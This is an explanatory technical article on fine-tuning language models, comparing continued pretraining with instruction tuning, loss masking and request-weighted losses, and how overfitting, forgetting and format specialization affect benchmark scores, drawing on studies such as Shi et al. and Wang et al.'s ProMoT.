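# Fine-tuning language models on pretraining text or on instruction data: effects on general ability and output format

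## Pretraining text, instruction data and what the training loss measures

A large language model is a program that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of ordinary writing, such as web pages, books and code. Most models then go through further training, called fine-tuning, which adapts them to a subject or teaches them to answer requests. Fine-tuning can use more running text like the pretraining text, or requests paired with answers. The choice affects what the model can do afterwards, but the loss, the number developers watch during training, is a poor guide to that effect.

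### The two kinds of data

Pretraining text has no division into question and answer. Here is an invented passage of the sort a web page might hold:

> A block of buried ice melted here after the glacier withdrew, and the hollow it left filled with water. In dry summers the lake shrinks and sheep graze on the bare clay.

Instruction data consists of requests and the answers the model should give. The same fact could appear as the request "Why does the valley have a lake at its north end?" with the answer "The valley has a lake at its north end because a block of buried ice melted there and left a hollow." Training software puts each pair in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The model receives the user's turn and the assistant's turn as one continuous sequence, each with an opening and a closing marker. When someone later uses the model, the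 software supplies everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the closing marker. Model families use different markers, and Lambert (2026) prints three templates, all different, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A base model has had only pretraining. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as text-completion systems, which continue the text they are given. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers Paris. He also prints real outputs from two models for the opening "The president of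 the united states in 2006 was". The outputs both contain the president's name but differ in form. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had instruction tuning and later training stages, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stops.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on pretraining text, while instruction fine-tuning trains it further on instruction data. Researchers do not always separate the terms this way. Chatterjee and colleagues, for instance, use "continual pretraining" for training on every token of an instruction pair, including the request.

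Either kind of training can update all of the model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or train a small addition to them. The most common way to train an addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes an original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 64, A and B together hold about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

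*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets from business customers. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3% and 13% of the parameters. LoRA's best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about 33 times higher than full fine-tuning's, so an experiment that uses the same rate for both methods puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

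### The loss and the perplexity

Pretraining and instruction fine-tuning minimize the same quantity. For a text of T tokens, the loss of a model with weights θ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

At each position, the software takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The result, measured in nats, is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for probability 0.5 and 4.61 for probability 0.01. The loss is the average of these values across tokens, so it measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

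Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports a perplexity of 12.66 for the base model Llama-2-7b on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and about 17.04 for its chat version. The corresponding losses are 2.54 and 2.84 nats per token, so the chat model's loss on this text is 0.30 nats per token higher. Meta trained the chat version on human preferences as well as instruction data, so the gap does not measure the effect of instruction data alone.

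Instruction fine-tuning usually adds one change, loss masking. Each token gets a weight m, which is 0 for the tokens of the request and 1 for those of the answer, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The request still influences the predictions, because the model conditions on it, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In continued pretraining, every token has a weight of 1. Chatterjee and colleagues' formula for the conventional loss averages over all answer tokens in the data, so a long answer counts for more than a short one.

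### Why losses on two datasets cannot be compared

A loss of 0.9 on one dataset and 2.4 on another does not mean that the model is better at the first. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here p is the true distribution of the text and q is the model's distribution. The first term, the entropy H(p), is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors, and it can shrink to zero but not below. The loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies as the best loss that any model can reach. For comparison, *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that applies the same loss to particle data, notes that a predictor with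 no information has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For the open model OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, this is 11.5 nats.

The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the text is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran OLMo 2 1B over web text, Wikipedia and poetry and found the poems markedly harder to predict, even with thousands of characters of context. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a limiting loss for OLMo of 2.20 nats per token on Wikipedia, 2.40 on the web corpus C4 and 3.28 on poetry. The limit tends to be lower for code than for ordinary language, which *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) attributes to strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms.

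Instruction data shows the same spread. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a separate loss floor for each of their four datasets, ranging from about 0.07 nats for customer support to 0.39 for a security task. The choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate explained almost none. They therefore report improvement over the starting model, stating that absolute loss is "not comparable across datasets". They attribute the differences to the number of answer tokens, which varies about twentyfold between the datasets, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of length from that of subject matter.

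Fitted floors are rough estimates because they extrapolate from a handful of model sizes. O'Neill and colleagues give an interval of 0.12 to 0.37 nats for one of theirs. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports floors of 1.30 for scientific papers and 0.00 for a collection of office e-mails. The floor of 0.00 cannot be literally true, since it would mean that a good enough model could predict every word of an e-mail.

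Tokenization and memorization also complicate loss comparisons. Tokenizers split text into tokens differently, so the ranking of two models can depend on whether loss is measured per token or per character. In the fits of *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, a model trained on the DCLM dataset has a higher limiting loss on C4 than OLMo per token (2.70 nats against 2.40) but a slightly lower one per character (0.71 bits against 0.72). A model may also predict a passage well because it saw that passage in training, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a lower loss on a different corpus does not by itself rule this out.

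One can compare a model's loss on a fixed text before and after training, but the average loss can hide which tokens improved.

### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of the tokens in a set of answers are form (stock openings, restated questions, headings and the end marker) and the other 60% are content. In the answer about the lake, for example, the first nine words restate the question and the information comes after them. Suppose also that training teaches the model the form almost perfectly but nothing about the content.

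| Text | Share of answer tokens | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 40% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Content | 60% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| All answer tokens | 100% | 1.70 | 0.92 |
| Web text, not trained on | – | 2.40 | 2.55 |

The average loss is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.70 before training and 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.92 afterwards. Perplexity on the answers falls from 5.5 to 2.5, but all of the improvement comes from learning their form. Perplexity on web text rises from 11.0 to 12.8, which a developer who plots only the training loss would not see.

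Another run might leave the loss on form at 2.0 and lower the loss on content from 1.5 to 1.2. This run has learned something about the subject, but its average loss falls only from 1.70 to 1.52. Anyone choosing between the runs by training loss would pick the other run, which learned no content.

Real instruction data also mixes form and content, although nobody can separate them exactly. The standard loss weighs every answer token equally, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) points out that some groups of tokens carry more knowledge than others. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a way to sort tokens automatically in transcripts of models that use software tools. They shuffled 1% of the data so that answers were paired with the wrong requests, then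 trained a model on it. If a token became easier to predict after this training, its predictability could not come from the request, so they classed it as boilerplate. They classed the rest as reasoning. In ordinary fine-tuning, boilerplate tokens had lower loss, and the model tended to overfit to them while learning the reasoning tokens insufficiently. The method probably misclassifies some form as reasoning, though. For example, shuffling makes a restated question unpredictable because it depends on the request, but copying a question takes no knowledge of the answer.

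*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a "dilution effect" in training on long reasoning transcripts, where the many easy tokens pull down the average loss. After training, a set of key reasoning tokens still had an average loss of 1.53 on transcripts from the model DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 on those from gpt-oss-120b, well above the average over all tokens. This high loss does not prove that the model failed to learn, because key reasoning tokens often occur where an argument could go several ways, and the lowest achievable loss there may be high.

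Learning the format is also useful, because a model must learn the end marker to stop at the right point. Lambert describes an exercise in which a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred steps of instruction fine-tuning, it gives concise answers that end properly.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) treats a lower loss on held-out instruction data as a sign of stronger instruction following. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar relation when the model, dataset and training method stayed fixed. Runs with lower loss on held-out examples generally received better scores from task-specific judges, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relation did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but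 still scored worse.

### Overfitting, forgetting and format specialization

Three different things can go wrong in fine-tuning, and a single disappointing score does not tell them apart.

Overfitting is a rise in loss on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. It happens when the model memorizes particular training examples. Training loss keeps falling, while validation loss, measured on held-out examples, falls and then rises. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs with 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum after about two epochs (passes through the data). By eight epochs, it had risen 40% to 120% above that minimum on the harder tasks. Yet the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved over the same period. A model can become overconfident about the exact wording of an answer, which raises the loss, and still write answers that satisfy a judge.

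Forgetting is a loss of performance that the model had before fine-tuning. It occurs on material outside the fine-tuning data, so a model can forget without overfitting. Bethune and colleagues measure it by the rise in loss on the pretraining corpus, and use that loss as a stand-in for general knowledge. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured each small fine-tuned model's perplexity on C4 and on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task. They preferred perplexity to accuracy because it is smoother and less noisy in small models. Developers commonly limit forgetting with replay or a KL penalty. Replay mixes text from an earlier training stage, or a substitute for it, into the fine-tuning data. A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the new model's predictions move away from the original model's.

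A model's loss on web text can rise without the model losing knowledge. After instruction tuning, a model may give more probability to text that reads like an answer and less to text that reads like an encyclopedia article. *Order Independence With Finetuning* reports that further training of the Llama-2 chat model lowered its perplexity on WikiText-103 from about 17.04 to 15.36 with one data format and 15.85 with another, and suggests that the extra training may have undone some of the instruction tuning. Fine-tuning aimed at the order of the options in a prompt is unlikely to have restored much lost knowledge, so part of the original rise in loss was probably a reversible shift in the style of text the model predicts.

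Format specialization occurs when a model learns the format of its training answers so strongly that it uses that format where it doesn't fit. A model trained only on one-word labels might respond to a request for a summary with one word. The model may still have all the knowledge needed for the summary, and a different prompt may elicit it.

Forgetting and format specialization are easy to confuse, because both lower scores on tasks outside the training data. O'Neill and colleagues tracked scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the customer-support data, and 0.34 after eight. Scores declined in about half of the configurations, with LoRA as much as with full fine-tuning. The researchers call this an erosion of general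 instruction following, but a model that always uses the layout of a support reply would also fail many of these checks. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model lost the ability to follow the instruction or applied the wrong format.

### Two ways of scoring a benchmark

The scoring method determines how much an answer in the wrong format affects a model's score. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which evaluators can grade in two ways.

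In probability scoring, the evaluator gives the model a question, computes the probability the model assigns to each listed choice, and takes the most probable choice as the model's answer. The model doesn't generate any text. When the choices are whole phrases, evaluators often divide each phrase's log-probability by its length, because longer phrases otherwise tend to score lower.

In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and the evaluator checks the text. Chatterjee and colleagues grade MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, by searching the generated text for the right answer, with some flexibility in what counts as a match. They use another language model to judge open-ended conversation.

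An answer in the wrong form directly lowers the score only under generation scoring. If the right choice is B and the model writes a sound paragraph that never mentions the letter, a program that searches for "B" marks it wrong. Under probability scoring, the same model gets the point as long as B is more probable than A, C and D. For example, if fine-tuning reduced hypothetical probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05 for the four letters to a hundredth of those values, the model would still choose B, even though it would now almost never write a bare letter. When a benchmark score drops sharply under generation scoring but stays about the same under probability scoring, format specialization is the more likely explanation. When both scores fall, forgetting becomes more plausible.

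A model's preference for a certain kind of answer can also affect probability scoring. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports that models trained from the start only on instruction–answer pairs consistently produced long answers and gave low probability to answer choices and short replies. If the probability of every choice falls equally, as with the four letters, the ranking stays the same. But the probabilities of choices with different lengths may fall by different amounts, which can change the top-ranked choice.

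## Training on the answer alone or on the whole text

Instruction fine-tuning usually differs from pretraining in both its text and its loss, because loss masking excludes the request and leaves only the answer. Including the request in the loss makes instruction training a little more like pretraining without changing the data. In experiments from 2024, this raised the loss on the training answers but lowered it on unseen answers, and the models kept more of their general ability. Later work found that the benefit varies with the data and that giving the request full weight is rarely best.

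### One formula for both losses

Give every request token the weight w_q and every answer token the weight w_a. The loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\, w_q \sum_{t \in Q} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) + w_a \sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \right]$$

Q and A are the positions of the request and answer tokens, and N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Chatterjee and colleagues call training with this loss weighted instruction tuning. Setting w_q = 0 and w_a = 1 gives the standard loss on answers alone. Setting both weights to 1 gives what Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) call Instruction Modelling in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. Their version leaves out the template markers but otherwise treats the example like pretraining text.

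The effect of including the request in the loss depends on how long the request is relative to the answer. In a dataset called Less MMLU Chat, the average request has 217 tokens and the average answer has 8, so answers supply under 4% of the tokens in the Instruction Modelling loss, which covers both. In LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, answers supply 91% of the tokens, so this loss is nearly the same as the loss on answers alone.

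The usual argument for masking the request, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that computing loss on it wastes training signal and can make the model memorize prompts. Masking is still common. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes two versions of a model, both trained only on assistant turns. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an exception, a model that learns by filling in hidden tokens. During fine-tuning, its developers hid tokens in both requests and answers, as they had in pretraining.

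### The 2024 experiments

Shi and colleagues trained the base model Llama-2-7B on seven instruction datasets, once with each loss. They tested the resulting models on 18 standard tasks, including knowledge questions, translation, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code. They also used AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

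| Training data | Examples | Tokens per request / answer | 18 tasks, answer only | 18 tasks, whole text | AlpacaEval, answer only | AlpacaEval, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 217 / 8 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 147 / 25 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 201 / 61 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 44 / 68 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
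| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 17 / 31 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 17 / 57 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 42 / 443 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks, so training on answers alone lowered the average every time. Training on the whole text lowered it less, and raised it slightly with LIMA. On Alpagasus Dolly 9k, for example, commonsense reasoning fell from 75.9 to 69.7 after training on answers alone, but only to 74.9 after training on the whole text. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, were less consistent and fell on two of the seven datasets.

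Part of the gain came from the choice of data. The Alpagasus sets contain examples that a language model had rated highly. When Shi and colleagues used random samples of the same size instead, the gains on the 18 tasks fell from 2.2–2.5 points to 0.7–0.9 points, because answer-only training did less damage with those samples.

### Lower training loss, worse results on unseen data

Shi and colleagues also compared the two models' losses, averaging over only the answer tokens for both so that the predictability of the requests would not affect the comparison. On the LIMA training examples, the answer-only model had a lower mean loss (1.37) than the whole-text model (1.45). On a sample of Tülu V2, a large mixture of instruction data that neither model was trained on, the answer-only model had a higher loss (1.32) than the whole-text model (1.17). The same reversal occurred after training on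 Alpagasus Dolly 3k and Less MMLU Chat.

Tülu V2 contains different kinds of requests from LIMA, so the gap may reflect poor transfer as well as overfitting in the strict sense. A more direct test of memorization is to give the models their training requests again and compare their replies with the training answers. For all seven datasets, the overlap, measured by BLEU on a 100-point scale, was lower after whole-text training, but only by 1 to 7 points.

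A KL penalty also protected the average on the 18 tasks, but the strongest setting, 1.0, stopped the model from learning to answer. On Alpagasus Dolly 9k, a penalty of 1.0 kept the average at 49.3, but the win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.04% instead of 2.28%. On LIMA, penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 made little difference to either score. Shi and colleagues tried nothing between 0.1 and 1.0, so a useful setting may exist in that range.

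Training loss can also be a poor guide within a single run. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), it fell from about 0.75 to 0.36 while validation loss reached a minimum of 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71. An earlier checkpoint was a better starting point than the final one for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), even validation loss was a poor guide. Training on people's comments and their stance labels cut it from 4.35 to 2.51 in one epoch, but the selected checkpoints identified the right stance 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the base model. Some of the checkpoints' outputs contained no usable label.

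A rising validation loss doesn't prove that a model has lost ability, as O'Neill and colleagues also found. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), extra epochs raised both validation loss and benchmark scores, but the overtrained models then gained less from reinforcement learning. In *EvoLM* (2025), more epochs kept helping on tasks like those in the training data, but performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked after two to four epochs. Similarly, in the pretraining experiments of *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones even as validation loss rose. The case for Instruction Modelling is stronger because benchmark scores and the loss on unseen answers both support it.

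### Long requests, short answers and few examples

On AlpacaEval, Instruction Modelling helped most when requests were long and answers were short. To test the effect of dataset size, Shi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from Tülu V2, with requests about ten times as long as the answers. Instruction Modelling helped more with the smaller samples.

Under both conditions, the standard loss covers few tokens. Less MMLU Chat has 13,533 examples but only about 110,000 answer tokens, few enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to memorize many of them. Its requests contain another 2.9 million tokens. Including them in the loss makes the model fit far more varied text, so less of each update goes into fitting the answers. LIMA has few examples but about 456,000 answer tokens, which may be why changing the loss made little difference there.

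The rule about length describes the AlpacaEval results better than the results on the 18 standard tasks, which measure general ability. The largest gains on those tasks came with the three Alpagasus datasets, whose requests are shorter than their answers. Gains were under a point each with the three Less datasets, whose requests are much longer.

Training on short answers can also harm a model by teaching it to be brief. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes fine-tuning on factual answers of about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shortened most tended to lose the most accuracy. This format specialization can happen without the model memorizing any particular answer. It probably doesn't explain the AlpacaEval gains, though, since Shi and colleagues found that Instruction Modelling did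 not consistently produce longer answers.

### Weights between zero and one

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set the request weight, which defaulted to 0.01. OpenAI described the setting as a way to stabilize training on short answers. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on two Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca instruction dataset. To make the short-answer version, they reversed most of the examples, so that the model was given a long answer and had to predict the request. The weight had a statistically significant effect only on this version, where the fitted optimum was 0.24. Small non-zero weights made the training loss fluctuate more, so stability does not explain the effect.

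Memorization explains only part of the effect. Models reproduced their training answers about equally well at every request weight up to 0.1, and less well above it. But scores on four benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, before memorization fell. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute these gains to the model's parameters staying closer to their pretrained values. Tests of long answers showed much larger gains, of around 20 percentage points, when the request weight was near 1. One possible explanation is that the requests in the reversed data contain long answers, so training on them also trains the model to write long answers.

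Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights on both the request and the answer. They used five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: LIMA, 52,000 cleaned Alpaca examples and 150,000 examples from Tülu V2. Each weight ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 pairs, excluding the pair of zeros, and 525 trained models in all. By average score on five benchmarks, the standard loss was best for none of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and weights of 1 and 1 were best for only one. They recommend a request weight of up to 0.5 and an answer weight of at least 0.5. The largest gain, from 53.2 to 64.0 for Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca, came with weights of 0.6 on requests and 0.4 on answers, which are outside the recommended range.

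The best weights beat the standard loss by 6.55% on average, but the median gain is between 2% and 3%. Nine of the 15 gains are below 5%, and the other six are above 10%. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 35 pairs of weights on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains. They then trained all the models further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Choosing the best weights again after this stage gave an average gain of 8%, but the weights chosen earlier gave only 2.44%.

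The standard loss's zero wins in 15 are weaker evidence against it than they seem. When the request weight is 0, lowering the answer weight from 1 to 0.4 multiplies the whole loss by 0.4. The model still learns to predict the same tokens, and Adam, the usual type of optimizer in fine-tuning, largely cancels the change in scale. The 35 pairs therefore include five nearly equivalent losses, only one of which counts as standard. On individual benchmarks, a request weight of 0 was best in more than 40% of cases, although only 14% of the pairs use it.

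The results also qualify the earlier finding about small datasets. On the small LIMA dataset, four of the five models gained about 2% or less, and five of the six gains above 10% came from the larger datasets. The best request weight tended to be higher when answers were long relative to requests. This is the opposite of the 2024 pattern, but the correlation is based on only three datasets.

Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at how training changed the probabilities that models give to requests and answers. After answer-only training on Tülu V2, all three models they plotted gave the requests a lower probability than before, even though they had read requests throughout training. Two of the three gave the answers about the same probability as before. Training on Tülu V2 requests alone, with no loss on the answers, still improved on the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval.

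### Extensions in 2026

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, applied the idea to agents, which issue commands and read the results. They trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 records of terminal sessions, either on the agent's turns alone or on the terminal output as well. The task prompt stayed masked in both cases. After fine-tuning, the two methods had similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the output as well succeeded in 7.2% of attempts, against 5.6% for the one trained on turns alone. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output did worse than its turns-only equivalent on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Training on the agent's turns alone also made the models worse than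 the base model at predicting terminal output, much as answer-only training had made models worse at predicting requests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict tool output may invent results instead of calling the tool. The benchmark gains that Zhang and colleagues found make widespread failure of this kind unlikely, but the benchmarks do not directly measure whether a model invents results.

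Other researchers select individual tokens to train on, instead of setting one weight for all requests and another for all answers. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 28.3 to 12.1. Selecting tokens at random kept the score at 28.0, and the paper's selection method raised it to 40.9. Since random selection prevented the drop, a plausible cause of the drop is fitting the full training data too closely.

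Experiments that change only the loss weights on request and answer tokens isolate the effect of the loss. Their results support overfitting as one reason why a model with low training loss can have weaker general ability. These experiments do not compare web text with instructions, because the tokens they add to the loss are requests from the same dataset. Web pages and books cover subjects and styles that may be missing from those requests, so training on such text could preserve abilities that changing the loss cannot.

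## A model trained on true-or-false answers, and other formatting errors

Changing the loss weights shows that a model can fit its training answers too closely, but it doesn't show whether the model is fitting their form or their content. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, separated the two by training a model on a task with only two possible answers. Within a few hundred steps, the model gave those answers to nearly every prompt, including requests to translate.

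### "True" as a summary

The model was mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters and no instruction training. Wang and colleagues trained it on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), in which a model reads two passages and judges whether the second follows from the first. The prompt ends with "Is it true or false?", and the answer is always "true" or "false". RTE has 2,490 training examples and each step used 64, so 300 steps are nearly eight passes through the data.

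During training, the researchers also gave the model trivia questions, each preceded by one solved example that showed the kind of answer they wanted. After 300 steps, the model replied "True" or "False" 90% of the time. After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

Another test asked for a one-sentence summary of a news article about Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote a summary that named the wrong race, "Hamilton won the British Grand Prix". After training on RTE, it wrote "True" instead of a summary.

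Training on English–French translation produced different errors. The model answered in French when asked for German. When Wang and colleagues asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, correctly answered Milwaukee, and then wrote more questions and answers. The model could still produce the correct answer, but the extra text would make its reply fail an exact-match test.

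### The shuffled-label test

Every RTE answer has the same form, so every training example pushes the model toward that form. The right choice between the two words changes from example to example. If each label is a single token, the loss on an example x with label y splits exactly into a part for form and a part for choice:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log\big[p(\text{True} \mid x) + p(\text{False} \mid x)\big] \;-\; \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{True} \mid x) + p(\text{False} \mid x)}$$

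The first term is the same whichever label is right. If an untrained model gives each label a probability of 0.02, the total loss is 3.91 nats, of which 3.22 come from the answer's form and only 0.69 from the choice between labels.

Wang and colleagues tested whether form dominates early training in a real model:

1. They took a batch of RTE examples and computed the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights.
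2. They shuffled the labels across the dataset, so that the labels no longer had any relation to the passages.
3. They computed the gradient again on the same inputs. Random labels carry no information about entailment, so a model can learn only the form from them.
4. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

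At the start of training, the cosine was close to 1, so the first updates taught the model almost only the answer format. After the researchers trained the model on the real labels for 400 steps, the cosine had dropped to about 0.2. Most of the drop came after step 300, around when the share of "True" and "False" replies levelled off.

The value at the start is stronger evidence than the value at step 400. Once the model always answers "True" or "False", the form term is near zero and shuffled labels mainly push the model to be less confident in its judgments, so the later gradient no longer reflects form alone. RTE is also an extreme case, because few tasks have answers with such a simple form.

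If early training mostly changes the form of a model's answers, its knowledge should survive. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies, which let them control what a model knew. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage.

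To test whether the model had lost the facts, they retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during those 150 steps, and to 96% for a copy taken at the end of the stage. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. Both sets of questions had short factual answers, so the drop can't have come from a change in answer format as obvious as mT5's. A steep loss can therefore be reversible, but its cause may be broader than the form of the answer.

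### ProMoT, a prompt that absorbs the form

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy called ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), which stores the output format outside the model in a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. The prompt had 100 vectors in their main experiments.

In the first stage, ProMoT freezes the model and trains only the soft prompt, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the model answer "True" or "False". In the second stage, ProMoT freezes the prompt, leaves it in place and trains the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps. Since the prompt already produces the right format, this stage mainly trains the model to choose the correct answer. Afterwards, the user keeps the prompt for tasks with the trained format and removes it for all others.

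ProMoT did about as well as standard fine-tuning on the trained tasks. It scored 92.8% on RTE, against 92.1% for standard fine-tuning, a difference of two answers on a test of 277 examples. On English–French translation, it scored 41.3 against 41.8 on the overlap measure BLEU. Its largest gain was on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 81.6% against 77.2%.

The methods differed far more on eight tasks that the model had not trained on. The table gives scores when the prompt included four solved examples. Each task is scored out of 100 on its own measure, such as accuracy or BLEU.

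| Test task | Before fine-tuning | RTE, standard | RTE, ProMoT | English–French, standard | English–French, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 49.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| WebQuestions (questions) | 13.0 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| English–German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
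| English–Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| XSum (summaries) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 11.7 | 20.6 |

Standard training on RTE reduced six of the eight scores to almost nothing, yet the average fell by only about two points. CB accepts "True" and "False" as answers, and its gain of 30 points offset most of the losses.

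With ProMoT, the model trained on RTE still answered trivia questions about as well as before. Training on French with ProMoT also made the model much better at translating into German and Romanian, whereas standard fine-tuning had nearly destroyed that ability. The gains in summarization are less certain. With one solved example in the prompt instead of four, the XSum score rose only from 6.4 to 7.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to judge entailment may have helped the model stick to its source. In the Grand Prix example, the ProMoT model named the right race.

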